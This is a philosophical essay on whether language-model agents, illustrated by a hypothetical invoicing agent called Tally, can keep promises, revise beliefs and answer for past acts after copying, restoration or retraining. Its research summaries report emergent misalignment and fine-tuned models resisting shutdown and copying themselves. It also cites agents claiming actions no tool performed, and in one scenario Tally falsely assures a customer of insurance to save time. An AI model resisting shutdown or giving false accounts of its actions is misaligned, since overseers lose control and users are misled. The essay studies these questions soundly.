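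Legal liability doesn't show that a corporation is a responsible agent. A dead person's estate can owe money, and so can a shell company with no staff, because creditors would otherwise lose out. Legislators could give AI systems legal personhood for similar practical reasons, without establishing that they are agents. If the workshop's directors simply signed whatever a majority shareholder sent them, the company would still owe the colleague 6,000 euros, but the shareholder could better explain why it had suspected him.

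## What carries commitments, revision and values in a language-model agent

Suppose the workshop company hands its payment reminders to a language-model agent called Tally. Such an agent is a language model with instructions, memory and tools that let it pursue tasks over many steps. On the 1st of the month, a customer asks for more time to pay. Tally replies that she has two more weeks and that it will write to her again on the 15th. If Mara had written that reply, she would have formed an intention that would normally last until the 15th. It is less obvious what lasts until then in Tally's case.

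### Parts that different people can change

The language model itself is a large set of numbers, called weights, which its developer fixes in training. Each time the model runs, it receives a text and produces a continuation. *Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents* (Perrier and Bennett, 2025) calls such a model stateless because it keeps no record of one exchange when it processes the next. Tally can refer back to a customer's earlier message only because other software copied that message into the new input. This software, called the scaffold, also supplies the model's instructions, stored notes and tools.

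| Part | What it holds in Tally's case | How long it lasts | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | General abilities and tendencies, such as politeness | Until the developer retrains or withdraws the model | The developer, or anyone with a copy of the weights |
| Instructions | Tally's name, its job and its limits | As long as the scaffold keeps adding them to the input | The company's staff |
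| Conversation | The customer's request and Tally's promise | Until the session ends or the text gets too long for the input | The customer and Tally add to it, and the scaffold can cut or summarize it |
| Stored memory | A note about the extra two weeks | Until someone deletes or overwrites it | Tally through its tools, the staff, and sometimes outsiders who get false text into it |
| Scaffold | The scheduler, access to email, and rules for building each input | Until engineers alter it | The engineers who maintain it |

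Perrier and Bennett argue that agents built like this struggle to meet four conditions that agency requires. An observer must be able to tell the agent from its surroundings, follow it through one session, recognize it in another, and describe it without contradiction. Any lasting identity it seems to have depends on how someone else selects, shortens and reinserts earlier text.

However, the workshop company also relies on files that other people could alter. Perrier and Bennett accept that corporations can have an identity through stable institutions such as the law. So a stateless model may not be the main obstacle. Tally could get its continuity from its files, as long as there were firm rules about who may change them.

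Researchers have paid less attention to such rules. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) classified 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions and found that these works focus more on collecting and retrieving the information than on controlling, repairing or giving it up. For each stored item, Ding and colleagues ask where it came from, who may use it, and whether it is evidence, a preference or a commitment to act. Suppose the customer writes on the 5th that Tally agreed to wait until the 30th, and the scaffold condenses the conversation into the note "payment due on the 30th". In a later session, nothing would distinguish that note from the record of a real promise.

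### Promises with nothing behind them

Whether Tally can write to the customer on the 15th depends on its scaffold. Without a scheduler, it won't run that day unless somebody sends it a message. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) calls a promise empty if the agent promises to do something after its turn ends but its setup gives it no way to do it. (A turn is everything the agent does between receiving a message and handing control back to the user.) The agent might lack a tool for the action or not be running at the promised time. The action might also depend on somebody else, as when a chatbot that can't contact any staff promises that a colleague will call.

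Even when an agent could keep a promise, it may have done nothing to make sure it will. Tang and colleagues call such a promise anchored if the agent calls a suitable tool in the same turn, for example to create a reminder, and unanchored if the promise appears only in the reply.

The test covered four models whose weights anyone can download: Gemma 4 12B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Ministral 3 14B. Each model received 293 requests to do something later, such as remind the user to pay the rent. A reply failed if it contained an empty or unanchored promise, or claimed to have done something that no tool had done. The failure rates below are for a general-purpose assistant whose instructions left out what would persist after the turn.

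| Tools available | Replies that failed |
|---|---|
| None | 45.9% |
| Basic tools, such as a clock and a calculator | 32.8% |
| Basic tools and a scheduler | 14.8% |
| Basic tools and a memory that lasts between sessions | 28.8% |
| Basic tools and a way to pass requests to human staff | 23.7% |

Even with a scheduler, 7.6% of the promises that needed a tool call were made without one, excluding replies that mainly asked for details such as the time.

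GPT-6.1 Sol, a frontier model from OpenAI, failed in only 4.4% of replies when it had no tools. It usually declined the request or told users how to get the result themselves. With a scheduler, it left 1.2% of its promises unanchored. The researchers report its results separately because they also used it to judge all the replies, including its own.

The rate of 45.9% depends heavily on the choice of requests. The researchers wrote just over half of them from templates, and those produced the most failures. Without tools, the four smaller models failed on 26.2% of requests taken from voice-assistant commands and on 12.0% of those taken from customer support. The automatic judge also marked some replies as failures when human annotators didn't. Correcting for all such false alarms would still leave an overall rate of at least 31.5%.

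Tang and colleagues also tried telling the models in plain sentences what they could and couldn't do between turns. The failure rate fell to 25.0% without tools but hardly changed with a scheduler. A stricter instruction, to schedule every promised action or make no promise, cut failures by 40.6 percentage points without tools. With a scheduler, it cut them by only 4.4 points, and the models' refusal rate on requests they could have met rose by 8.8 points.

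The definition builds on Singh's idea of a social commitment, which can exist without the debtor intending anything. So an empty promise might still create an obligation. A man who promises to repay a loan with money he will never have still owes the money. If Tally's promise is empty, the obligation to the customer would most naturally fall on the workshop company, which let Tally deal with her.

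Even an anchored promise falls well short of an intention in Bratman's sense. Mara's plan to repay the owner led her to take a second job and turn down a trip. Suppose that on the 10th a manager tells Tally to pass every unpaid invoice to a debt collector. The reminder set for the 15th wouldn't prevent this. Tally's promise can affect what Tally does that day only if the scaffold puts it into the input and the model then makes an exception for the customer. The benchmark doesn't test for that, and it would count even a reminder set for the wrong day as an anchor.

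### Evidence and pushback

Tally should stop asking for the money if the customer shows that the invoice was wrong, but not if she only complains. Rousse's contrast between normative revision and causal updating depends on this difference, and researchers have tried to measure the difference in language models in several experiments.

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. The researchers then gave them advice from a fictitious second model, with an invented figure for its accuracy. The advice agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it or was blank. The researchers either left the first answer visible in the conversation or replaced it with "xx".

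Gemma 3 12B, the model studied most closely, changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when its first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. Random sampling explains some of the changes, but it affected both conditions, and the weights were the same in both. So the text of the conversation was part of what kept the model to its answer, and anyone who controls the scaffold can delete that text.

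The stated accuracy let the researchers calculate how much the advice should have mattered. Suppose a model is 80% confident in answer B, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time chooses A. By Bayes' rule, its confidence in B should become:

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 0.63

It should therefore keep its answer, but with less confidence. An adviser who is right only half the time should make no difference. By this standard, the models gave too much weight to advice that contradicted them and treated supporting advice differently. They also held too firmly to answers they could see.

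The advice in that experiment counted as evidence because it came with a stated accuracy. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) points out that none of the conditions challenged an answer without asserting another one. Other studies have tested that kind of challenge. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), asking "Are you sure?" changed 4–11% of answers, depending on the model, while false counterclaims changed 15–34%.

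Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, pushed back on two very small models' answers to trivia questions. The models swapped a correct answer for a wrong one in 41.8% and 43.1% of cases, but corrected only about 13% of their wrong answers under the same pushback. If the pushback had simply led the models to check their answers more carefully, it should have fixed more errors than it caused.

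*Not One Belief* (2026) found that when a user disputed a short factual answer, the alternative answer in the user's message accounted for almost all of the effect on the model's answer, and the statement that the model was wrong accounted for very little. If the same holds for Tally, a customer who writes "I think it was 900 euros" would affect its answer more than one who writes "that figure is wrong". Such a change looks more like copying a number than giving in to a person, and neither is revision for a reason.

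Even a change in the right direction can have the wrong source. Guo and Cui (2026), in *BeliefScope*, therefore vary evidence and pressure separately, with both favoring the same conclusion. Suppose the question is whether a customer's payment has failed. The evidence is a notice from the bank, and the pressure is a manager who wants Tally to say that it failed. Tally might report these probabilities, which are invented:

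| | No pressure | Pressure |
|---|---|---|
| No evidence | 30% | 50% |
| Evidence | 80% | 90% |

The evidence adds 50 percentage points without pressure and 40 with it, an average of 45. The pressure adds 20 points without evidence and 10 with it, an average of 15. Someone who saw only the rise from 30% to 90% could not tell how much of it came from the bank's notice.

Guo and Cui compared Qwen3-8B and Llama3.1-8B in 36 scenarios. Broad differences between the models could change with the comparison message, sampling method or answer format, though some narrower patterns within a model were stable. A low rate of giving in can also be misleading, because some instructions that reduced yielding made a model move in the opposite direction from the one requested. An agent that automatically contradicts its user isn't weighing reasons either. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*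 (2026) warns that making models less eager to agree can also make them worse at responding to real evidence.

A model's most basic commitments can also give way under argument. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026) found, for each model and foundational claim tested, at least one line of argument that made the model abandon or suspend the claim. The study didn't report how often this happened across runs, and it didn't test people in the same way. The arguments were manipulation strategies, and although being open to argument isn't in itself a defect, an agent that revises for reasons would have to tell such strategies apart from good arguments.

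### Values that change in training

The weights stay fixed in all these experiments. Further training changes them and can also change what looks like the agent's evaluative orientation. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that training a model on a narrow task could make it behave badly in unrelated conversations, which they called emergent misalignment. In their best-known experiment, they trained models on code with security flaws. According to *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), about 20% of GPT-4o's responses were misaligned after such training, and about 50% of the newer GPT-4.1's.

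Code isn't essential to the effect. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. Adjusting the model's internal activity toward honesty while it was running then lowered the rate to between 20.8% and 24.2%, so its apparent values shifted again without further training.

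Training adjusted these models' weights to make the sample answers more likely, and this also made the models more broadly reckless or dishonest. Nobody gave them an argument for being that way, so the change is replacement, like the blow to the injured Mara's head or the new values that neuroscientists gave Jason.

The new conduct may not be entirely new, however. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) argues that narrow training draws on a pattern the model already contains. It describes an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt, who removed the internal signal for a misaligned persona throughout a training run. Broad misalignment fell from 4.75% to 1.6%, while the model kept the narrow coding skill. Removing a random signal of the same size left misalignment at 4.4%. But in a different kind of training run, pushing the model away from the persona raised misalignment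 from about 24% to about 51%.

If this is right, a better human comparison may be a blow that released an impulse Mara had always kept in check. She would have had the impulse before the blow, but its new influence on her still wouldn't be her doing.

Another difficulty is that a model's good conduct also comes from training. If values installed by training can't be a model's own, then its original honesty isn't its own either. Frankfurt similarly argued against historicists that circumstances outside people's control shape everyone. One could reply that values become an agent's own once it has had a real chance to examine them, but the experiments on pushback make it hard to say what would count as a real chance for a language model.

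Developers also have several quick ways to reverse emergent misalignment, as *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) notes, but the repair can be superficial. In experiments described in *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), later harmless training hid the problem from general tests, but the models still behaved badly when a prompt resembled the original training material. Rao and colleagues (2026) put models through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment and concluded that the evidence for both the effect and its repair may be weaker than it seems.

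### All the parts at once

Suppose Tally's instructions give it a name (Tally), a role (writing to customers about invoices), a limit (never threatening anyone) and a goal (collecting every debt by the end of the quarter). To save space, the scaffold includes only one of these in the input at each of four steps. If the staff ask about its name at the first step, its role at the second, its limit at the third and its goal at the fourth, Tally can answer every question correctly. But if it has to write to a late payer at the fourth step, its input contains the goal but not the limit.

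*Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (Perrier and Bennett, 2026) proposes two scores to detect this. Both divide the agent's activity into windows of several steps. The weak persistence score is the share of windows in which each ingredient is active at some step. The strong persistence score is the share in which all the ingredients are active together at one step. An ingredient counts as active only if it can affect the model's next output, so a note in storage that nobody has retrieved doesn't count.

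In the example, the four steps form one window, which satisfies the weak condition but fails the strong one. Suppose an engineer examines 20 windows. In 18 of them, each of the four ingredients appears at some step, but in only five do all four appear at the same step. The weak score is then 18/20 = 0.9 and the strong score is 5/20 = 0.25. The strong score cannot exceed the weak one, because any window with all four ingredients active at the same step also has each of them active at some step.

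Adding memory doesn't necessarily help. Perrier and Bennett show that retrieving documents can raise the weak score but lower the strong one, because long documents can push part of the agent's instructions out of its limited input. They also distinguish what an agent says about itself from the commitments that guide it and from the state of its scaffold. For example, an agent may say that it never stores personal data while its memory module saves every conversation to disk.

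They haven't yet measured either score in real agents. Their theory also seems to overstate the role of the input. They hold that an ingredient can constrain the next action only if it is effectively present in the text the model processes. But emergent misalignment shows that changing a model's weights can change its conduct even when the text stays the same. Training could likewise make Tally reluctant to threaten people, and that reluctance could restrain it at the fourth step even if the input contained no instruction about threats.

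Requiring an agent to keep everything in mind at all times would also be too strict. Mara doesn't think about her name or her promise every time she pays an invoice. Her promise only has to influence decisions that bear on it, such as whether to spend the instalment on a trip.

### When "I" stops meaning Paul

In February 2026, a user greeted his personal agent, Paul, and the agent replied by referring to Paul as someone else. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5 and had received a series of automatic "heartbeat" messages that checked whether it had anything to do. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, first suspected that these repeated messages had worn the persona away. But the failure never occurred in 46 tests that kept Paul's description in the instructions, including an exact replay of the incident.

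The cause was in the scaffold, which added Paul's description to the instructions when a session began but left it out whenever the session resumed. The input still included the earlier conversation, which contained plenty of information about Paul.

Fraile Navarro then ran sessions with between one and fifteen heartbeat messages. When the scaffold supplied the description on every turn, none of 20 sessions failed. When it supplied the description only at the start, 37 of 40 failed. All ten sessions with only one heartbeat message failed. But the conversation could sometimes preserve the persona. When a human exchange full of details about Paul preceded the resumed turn, instead of a heartbeat message, none of 20 sessions showed the split. Restoring the description also brought Paul back in all ten sessions that tested this.

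Contradicting the agent, as the original user had done, restored normal conversation in 13 of the 37 failed sessions. But normal conversation did not reliably indicate the agent's identity. In a follow-up, the researcher asked agents that seemed to have recovered, "who am I talking to right now?" Only one of 18 answered as Paul, compared with all 17 agents that had kept the description. He devised this scoring method after the coders disagreed about the original categories, but the original scoring gave a similar result, with none of the 18 answering as Paul, compared with 15 of the 17.

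Having a record of a commitment is different from treating it as one's own. The amnesiac Mara can read the owner's letter and accept that the promise was hers. During one failed recovery, Paul's agent had the whole conversation in its input but replied that the exchange was "not for me". If Paul had promised the user something, the record of that promise would have been in the input too.

The study didn't test promises, though, and it covered only one model and one kind of scaffold. An agent that answers "I'm Claude" might still do what it had promised as Paul, just as an actor can drop a stage name and still honor a contract. The heartbeat messages were automatic, but their content also differed from that of the human exchange, so it isn't clear which difference mattered.

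### Training a model to say what it is

Developers can also change what "I" refers to by changing the weights. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, trained five models to describe themselves as one of five things: their weights, the process now running, their model family, their goal or their preferences. Each version learned from 1,200 short dialogues that stated what the model was and when it would end. The researchers removed anything from the dialogues that expressed a wish, an intention or a value.

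They then gave the models hypothetical choices. In the first set, someone proposed to end one of the five things and keep the rest. In other sets, the model had to decide whether an identical copy was itself, whether to accept shutdown so another system could take over, and how to set up its successor. The table gives averages over the five models.

| What "I" refers to | Rise in rejecting its end | Calls an identical copy itself | Accepts shutdown for an identical copy | Accepts shutdown for an unrelated system | Makes its successor a continuation of itself |
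|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special training | – | Under 1% | 47% | 58% | 4% |
| Weights | 45 points | 70% | 74% | 18% | 11% |
| Running process | 52 points | 0% | 11% | 5% | 10% |
| Model family | 27 points | 39% | 74% | 28% | 48% |
| Goal | 8 points | 80% | 95% | 52% | 44% |
| Preferences | 24 points | 83% | 84% | 13% | 43% |

In 14 of 20 comparisons, the models became less likely to reject the loss of something they had not learned to identify with, so they had not simply become more resistant to change. The versions that could exist in several places at once also approved copying themselves in 42–53% of cases, compared with 15% without the special training, even though the copy would bring no practical benefit.

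The dialogues contained no claim that ending is bad, so the models probably already tended to preserve whatever they counted as themselves, and the training directed that tendency at something new. Hao and Ho used a single random seed, forced choices and an automatic judge, so their results show what the models chose in imagined situations, not what they would do with real control over a copy.

When Tally writes "I will write to you again on the 15th", the word "I" could stand for any of the five. If it stands for the running process, whatever made the promise may cease to exist within minutes. But it would be strange if a developer could cancel the customer's claim just by training Tally to describe itself as the running process. The same objection applied to letting Mara's debt depend on whether people felt she was still the same person.

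### What a transcript leaves out

Natangelo (2025), in *The Narrative Continuity Test*, sets out what a system would have to do to remain the same partner in conversation over time. It would have to:

- remember important facts and recall them when they matter
- keep its goals until it completes or openly revises them
- correct its own mistakes in a way that lasts
- keep a stable style and stable positions
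- stay in its role

In one of Natangelo's examples, a user has an inherited condition in which certain drugs can destroy red blood cells. The system suggests aspirin, and the user objects that it carries this risk. The system drops the aspirin but doesn't apply the correction to its next suggestion, an antibiotic with a similar warning.

The test also requires a system to say when it changes a goal or position, to give reasons for changing a position, and to treat a revised goal as a new commitment. These requirements describe fairly well how answerability would look from outside. But Natangelo offers a conceptual framework, with no procedure for running the test or threshold for passing it. Some of Paul's apparently recovered agents might have done well on a version covering facts, goals and style, since their conversation seemed normal until someone asked who they were.

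Researchers can learn more about an agent's organization from its behavior when they change one part and hold the others fixed. Hiding Gemma's first answer showed that seeing that answer made Gemma less likely to change it, and restoring Paul's description showed that the instructions maintained the persona. These results still show only what an agent's behavior depends on, and a system could depend on the right information without treating it as a reason. For example, the imaginary device produced the same beliefs in the owner as Mara's confession would have, but did so by rewriting them.

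People face a version of this problem with each other, since the owner can't look inside Mara's head either. But over the years he can watch how she handles mistaken callers, angry customers and her own mistakes, and form a reasonable view of whether she responds to reasons. He can also usually assume that nobody rewrites her memories or values overnight. Tally's customer can't assume that, so to know whether the agent that writes to her on the 15th is still organized like the one that made the promise, she would need a record of every change to its weights, instructions, memory and scaffold, which the transcript of their conversation doesn't contain.

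## Whether an artificial system could answer for its past after copying or retraining

Even a full record of the changes to Tally would show the customer only which parts of the agent had lasted since the promise, not whether Tally is the kind of thing that can owe anybody an answer. Most people would probably say that it isn't, and would blame whoever built or deployed it. Several arguments support this view.

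### Knowing that it was me

Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller (2021), in *First-person representations and responsible agency in AI*, examined the usual conditions for moral responsibility to find which ones a machine would fail. One condition is control. On a popular account, people control what they do if they can notice the reasons for and against it and act accordingly. A machine doesn't need a special moral sensor to notice such reasons. People can tell that a swimmer needs help because he is shouting and waving, which a machine can also detect.

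The other condition is awareness. An agent has to be able to know what it is doing, whether it is wrong, what the consequences will be and what it could do instead. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller think a machine could in principle represent the consequences, the alternatives or the moral status of an act. They also think being aware of these things means having the information available for reasoning and action, which doesn't obviously require conscious experience.

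But an agent must also know that the act is its own, and they see a difficulty here. They imagine a test that changes the color of a person's nose if she has COVID-19. Marta takes it, misreads the result in bad light and leaves for the cinema. A neighbor shouts that Marta is going to the cinema with COVID-19. If she doesn't realize that she is the Marta in question, she knows that Marta is doing something wrong but not that she herself is. More facts about the world wouldn't necessarily help. Two robots could know everything about the room they are in, including that one robot is talking and the other is beeping, without either knowing which one it was.

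Philosophers disagree about what this first-person knowledge requires. Some explain it by conscious experience, and if they are right, nobody can yet tell whether a machine could have it. Sebastián has elsewhere traced it to the way living things maintain themselves, and he and Rudy-Hiller see no reason in principle why a machine couldn't maintain itself in the same way. A few philosophers deny that first-person knowledge is a special kind. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller think that if these philosophers are right, the common reluctance to hold machines responsible has no good basis.

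The agent that stopped speaking as Paul had something like Marta's problem. Restoring Paul's description fixed this, so the behavior that goes with first-person knowledge depends at least partly on design. The philosophical theories disagree about whether the repaired agent knew that the words had been its own or only produced the right sentences.

Farina (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence Systems, Responsibility and Agential Self-Awareness*, sets a higher standard. She argues that an agent can't represent itself as the one acting unless it already has a minimal self, by which she means a sense that its experiences belong to it. In her example, Eva throws a cricket ball at a shop window, unaware that she is the one throwing it. A recording of the throw might be enough to make Eva at least partly responsible in law, but Farina doesn't think it would make her morally responsible. A log of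 Tally's messages would be like that recording.

Philosophers usually connect the sense of ownership with having a living body. Farina doesn't conclude that artificial selves are impossible, and she discusses a swimming artificial stingray that Harvard researchers engineered from tissue. But her condition comes close to excluding software-only agents in principle. It is also the hardest condition to check, because the sense of ownership seems to require an ability to sense. Farina therefore thinks the matter may depend on whether machines can be conscious.

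### A continuity that other people supply

Even if Tally knew what it was doing when it wrote to a customer, the agent she complains to a week later might not be the one that wrote to her. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller set this problem aside and ask only about synchronic responsibility, which an agent can have for an act even if it ceases to exist immediately afterwards.

In *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind*, a paper about consciousness, Khadangi (2026) argues that before asking whether "the AI" feels anything, people should specify which physical process they mean and which later process continues it. He proposes that a candidate for consciousness must be a single continuing process that inherits the consequences of distinctions it drew earlier, and that this inheritance must be "non-delegable", so no other process can take it over.

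In his tests on models with public weights, a copied state behaved exactly like the live one when both received the same random numbers. He could also save a state, end the process and rebuild the state in a new process. The computation carried on as before, but by his definition the continuity had been broken. Bertina and Shakeri (2026) argue more loosely in *Irresponsible Counselors* that an agent's apparent stability comes from the surrounding infrastructure, which is close to Perrier and Bennett's point.

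Applying Khadangi's criterion to responsibility is an inference, and it would have a strange result. If the scaffold loaded Tally's saved state into a new process every morning, customers would unknowingly deal with a new agent each day, one not responsible for what the earlier ones did. Khadangi's experiments show that researchers can distinguish a continuing process from a rebuilt one, but because the experimenter stipulated the break, they don't show that the distinction matters to anyone Tally has wronged.

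The amnesiac Mara and the workshop company also depend on outside support for their continuity. The word "non-delegable" is still useful because it distinguishes blame from debt. Mara's brother could take over her instalments but not her guilt. If Khadangi's criterion applied to responsibility at all, it would therefore be a bigger problem for blame than for debt. Even then, engineers could design around the problem by keeping a single process running.

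### Nothing to lose

Another argument is that sanctions don't matter to a machine. Fining Tally would be pointless if it has no money and doesn't want any, and nobody knows whether anything can be bad for it. Carlsson thinks an agent is blameworthy only if it deserves to feel guilty, and Fazeli thinks it must deserve to be harmed. A system with no feelings couldn't meet Carlsson's condition, and one with no interests couldn't meet Fazeli's.

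Cranefield and Oren (2026) offer a partial reply in *Designing for Accountable Agents*. Engineers generally design software agents to be rational, and a rational agent would put more effort into goals it is accountable for to avoid sanctions. If it still failed, it could use the accountability process to point out circumstances beyond its control. So a sanction could influence Tally. But people who blame someone usually mean that she deserves it, and an engineer who subtracts a hundred points for every late delivery gives Tally an incentive to be punctual without making it deserve anything.

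A better reply to the argument from sanctions is that sanctions are only part of what people want when they hold someone to account. Cranefield and Oren adopt a three-phase description of accountability, in which one party explains what it did, and the other questions it, then reaches a judgment and may impose a sanction. They also list other remedies, such as correcting the error, paying compensation and guaranteeing that it won't happen again. An agent that felt nothing could in principle do much of this. So the argument is strong as an objection to blaming such an agent, but weak as an objection to asking it for reasons or compensation.

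Engineers could give today's agents much of what they lack, including memory they can't lose by accident, a stable description of themselves, funds to pay with and goals that sanctions affect. Critics claim that other obstacles hold in principle, and these concern experience. They apply if first-person knowledge requires consciousness and software can never be conscious, or if blame requires the ability to suffer and software can never suffer.

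### What might be enough

In *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, Fleig-Goldstein (2026) tries to avoid questions about inner experience. He thinks an agent can be accountable if it has strong enough commitments to the relevant norms. Someone committed to punctuality may often be late, but she must be prepared to criticize herself or accept criticism, and to try to do better. A tendency to act in a certain way isn't enough for commitment, and neither is a tendency to develop such a habit. For example, a person who would easily get hooked on social media is not committed to using it.

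Current methods for reading beliefs off a model's internal states generalize badly, so engineers can't rely on them to find out whether a model believes, for example, that it ought to be punctual. Fleig-Goldstein therefore proposes testing performance instead. An agent has a "meta-reflective capacity" toward a goal if, when its resources change, it changes its way of thinking so that it still does as well as its resources allow. He claims that this capacity is necessary and sufficient for being committed to a norm.

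Suppose Tally also arranges deliveries and checks every route for roadworks, and an engineer halves its computing budget. An agent committed to delivering on time would start checking only the routes where trouble is likely. One that kept checking every route and used up its budget by noon would fail the test. An agent's commitment is stronger if it can adapt to more severe cuts.

This is probably not sufficient. A car's navigation software might switch to a quicker method when memory runs short, but nobody would say that it accepts criticism. Fleig-Goldstein could answer that such software adapts to very few changes, so its commitment is extremely weak, but even a weak commitment seems too much to attribute to it.

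The claim that commitment is necessary also has an odd consequence. In Fleig-Goldstein's first, rough classification, an agent that violates a norm it was never committed to is incompetent, and so not morally accountable. A swindler who had never cared about honesty could then not be blamed, although his victims might think his indifference to honesty was the worst thing about him. Fleig-Goldstein could reply that the swindler's other commitments make him accountable, but he would have to explain which ones count.

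Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, gives continuity over time a larger role. She lists five criteria for a digital agent:

- It tracks and protects its own continued operation.
- It can start actions without waiting for a request.
- Its beliefs, intentions and dispositions carry over from one time to another.
- It can recognize reasons and regulate its behavior by them, at least some of the time.
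- It has a stable "personality frame" of reasoning abilities, preferences and higher-order goals.

Sekatskaya thinks current models already meet the criterion about reasons to some extent, and that a single chat session has its own continuity. Future agents would need a memory that carries their character across sessions. She claims that a system that met all the criteria would be capable of free will in the compatibilist sense, which holds that free will can exist in a world governed entirely by natural causes.

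Her argument assumes functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, whether in a brain or a computer. Anyone who thinks that first-person knowledge requires experience, and that causal roles can't guarantee experience, will reject the sufficiency claim. Her account of change is useful even to them. She argues that an agent's change of character counts as its own if it develops from within and fits the existing frame, and that an overwrite from outside without the agent's consent is manipulation.

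*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) starts from what a society needs. It treats personhood as a bundle of obligations that people assign to something they can identify and address, rather than as a hidden property. People can combine obligations differently for different purposes. Maritime law lets a claimant sue a ship, so the ship has obligations to others. Some legal systems treat a river as a person mainly so that others have obligations to it. An ownerless AI agent that causes harm might need a bundle like the ship's, while an AI that a family came to regard as an elder might need one like the river's.

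Here responsibility can be assigned to something that has no mental capacity. This works well for debts and compensation, but it doesn't make blame fitting. For example, a port can hold a ship until somebody pays, without anyone having to resent the ship.

### One promise and four operations

To see what these views imply together, suppose Tally passes Fleig-Goldstein's test and meets Sekatskaya's criteria, and the law has given it a bundle of obligations and a fund of 20,000 euros to meet them.

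On 1 May, Tally promises to deliver twenty chairs by the 30th to Noor, who is about to open a restaurant. On the 10th, as her tables are about to leave the workshop, it assures her that they are insured. It hasn't checked, because checking would delay the shipment and it cares more about speed than accuracy. The truck overturns, the tables turn out to be uninsured, and Noor loses 4,000 euros. On the 15th, engineers either pause Tally for three days, copy it, restore it from a backup made on 28 April, or retrain it to care more about accuracy than speed.

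Most of the verdicts below are inferences from theories about people and companies. A dagger marks those based on Schwitzgebel's or Sekatskaya's writing about AI.

| Operation | Can it act as an agent now? | Does it owe the chairs? | Is it to blame for the false assurance? | Must it repair the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause and resume | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Copy | Both can | Yes, one set between them | Both are | Yes, one sum between them |
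| Restore from backup | Yes | Probably† | Probably not† | Yes, from the fund |
| Retrain | Doubtful at first† | Yes | Less or not at all for Khoury, as much as ever for Clarke | Yes |

Pausing Tally is like a night's sleep, as long as everything comes back when it resumes. The scaffold that dropped Paul's description shows that some things may not come back. If the pause lasted past the 30th, Noor would still be owed her chairs, but Tally would have broken its promise through no fault of its own, and whoever paused it would have to answer for the delay.

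A copy made on the 15th cares more about speed than accuracy because the original did. On Khoury's view, the copy is therefore a successor, like the two women who each got half of Mara's brain, and it shares the blame. The debt is still for twenty chairs in total, so Noor could end up with forty if the copies don't coordinate.

But copies are easy to make, which weakens the comparison. If the company sold the copy to a dairy in another country and the rule for Mara's two successors applied, Noor could demand her chairs from the dairy's agent. On the pragmatic view, a legislator could avoid this by attaching the obligations to one registered agent and its fund. But a company could then switch off the original, leave the debts with it, and continue its business with the copy. The rule would therefore need exceptions like the ones courts use when a company sells its assets to itself under a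 new name.

Restoration from a backup is the hardest case. In *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel imagines Shriya, a conscious AI person who dies in a parachuting accident. A week later, a new body arrives with a mind restored from a five-month-old backup. In July, after the backup was made, Shriya had promised to give lectures in China. Schwitzgebel suggests that the restored Shriya should perhaps keep the promise, but that she might not have to if the backup were five years old, and presumably wouldn't have to if it had restored her as a child.

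He also asks whether she should go to prison for a crime committed in July, and gives her an argument against it. If technicians had installed the backup in a second body immediately, that second Shriya would have lived her own life and would not be guilty of what the first one did in July. They actually installed the same backup a few months later, and it is hard to see why the delay should make her guilty.

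The argument applies to Tally as well. The agent that misled Noor and the restored agent both come from the April version, but the restored agent inherited nothing from the one that misled her. The amnesiac Mara, by contrast, inherited her wish to look infallible from the woman who altered the ledger. On Khoury's account of connectedness, Mara therefore seems blameworthy but the restored Tally does not. Noor would still have good reason to distrust the restored Tally, since it has the same priorities and hasn't learned anything from the accident.

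One could object that Tally is the same agent and has only lost its memory of two and a half weeks. Clarke, who holds that guilt is permanent, would then say Tally is still to blame. Schwitzgebel thinks being the same person would become a matter of degree for such beings, and people would need new concepts. That may be right, but Noor needs a decision about her chairs before anyone works out those concepts.

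Noor's claim is easier to settle than the question of blame. Schwitzgebel's restored Shriya gets the original's possessions, and the restored Tally would presumably keep the 20,000 euros. It would be unfair for Tally to keep that money and disown the debts against it. It also matters less to Noor who keeps the promise than it would to an audience that had invited a particular lecturer. If the backup dated from 5 May instead, Tally would remember promising Noor the chairs and still intend to deliver them, but would not know about the false assurance.

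A reader of Schwitzgebel's essay objected that an agent could exploit a rule that clears it once it is restored to an earlier state. An agent that didn't mind losing a few months could commit a crime, enjoy the proceeds and then restore itself. The reader concluded that the restored agent must be punished, and suggested that if there were many copies, each might bear a small share.

This is a good reason for a legislator to act, but it doesn't show that the restored agent is to blame. Keeping the debts attached to the fund would remove much of the gain whenever somebody discovered the harm. An agent that had planned the crime before making the backup would still have the plan after being restored, so others could blame it for planning the crime.

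Retraining raises the same problem as Mara's injury. If engineers simply overwrite Tally's priorities, Khoury and Clarke would disagree about whether it is still to blame for what it did before, just as they do about Mara. Sekatskaya would also doubt its responsibility for what it does afterward. She thinks such an overwrite undermines free agency, so if Tally then checked the insurance before answering, the credit might belong to the engineers.

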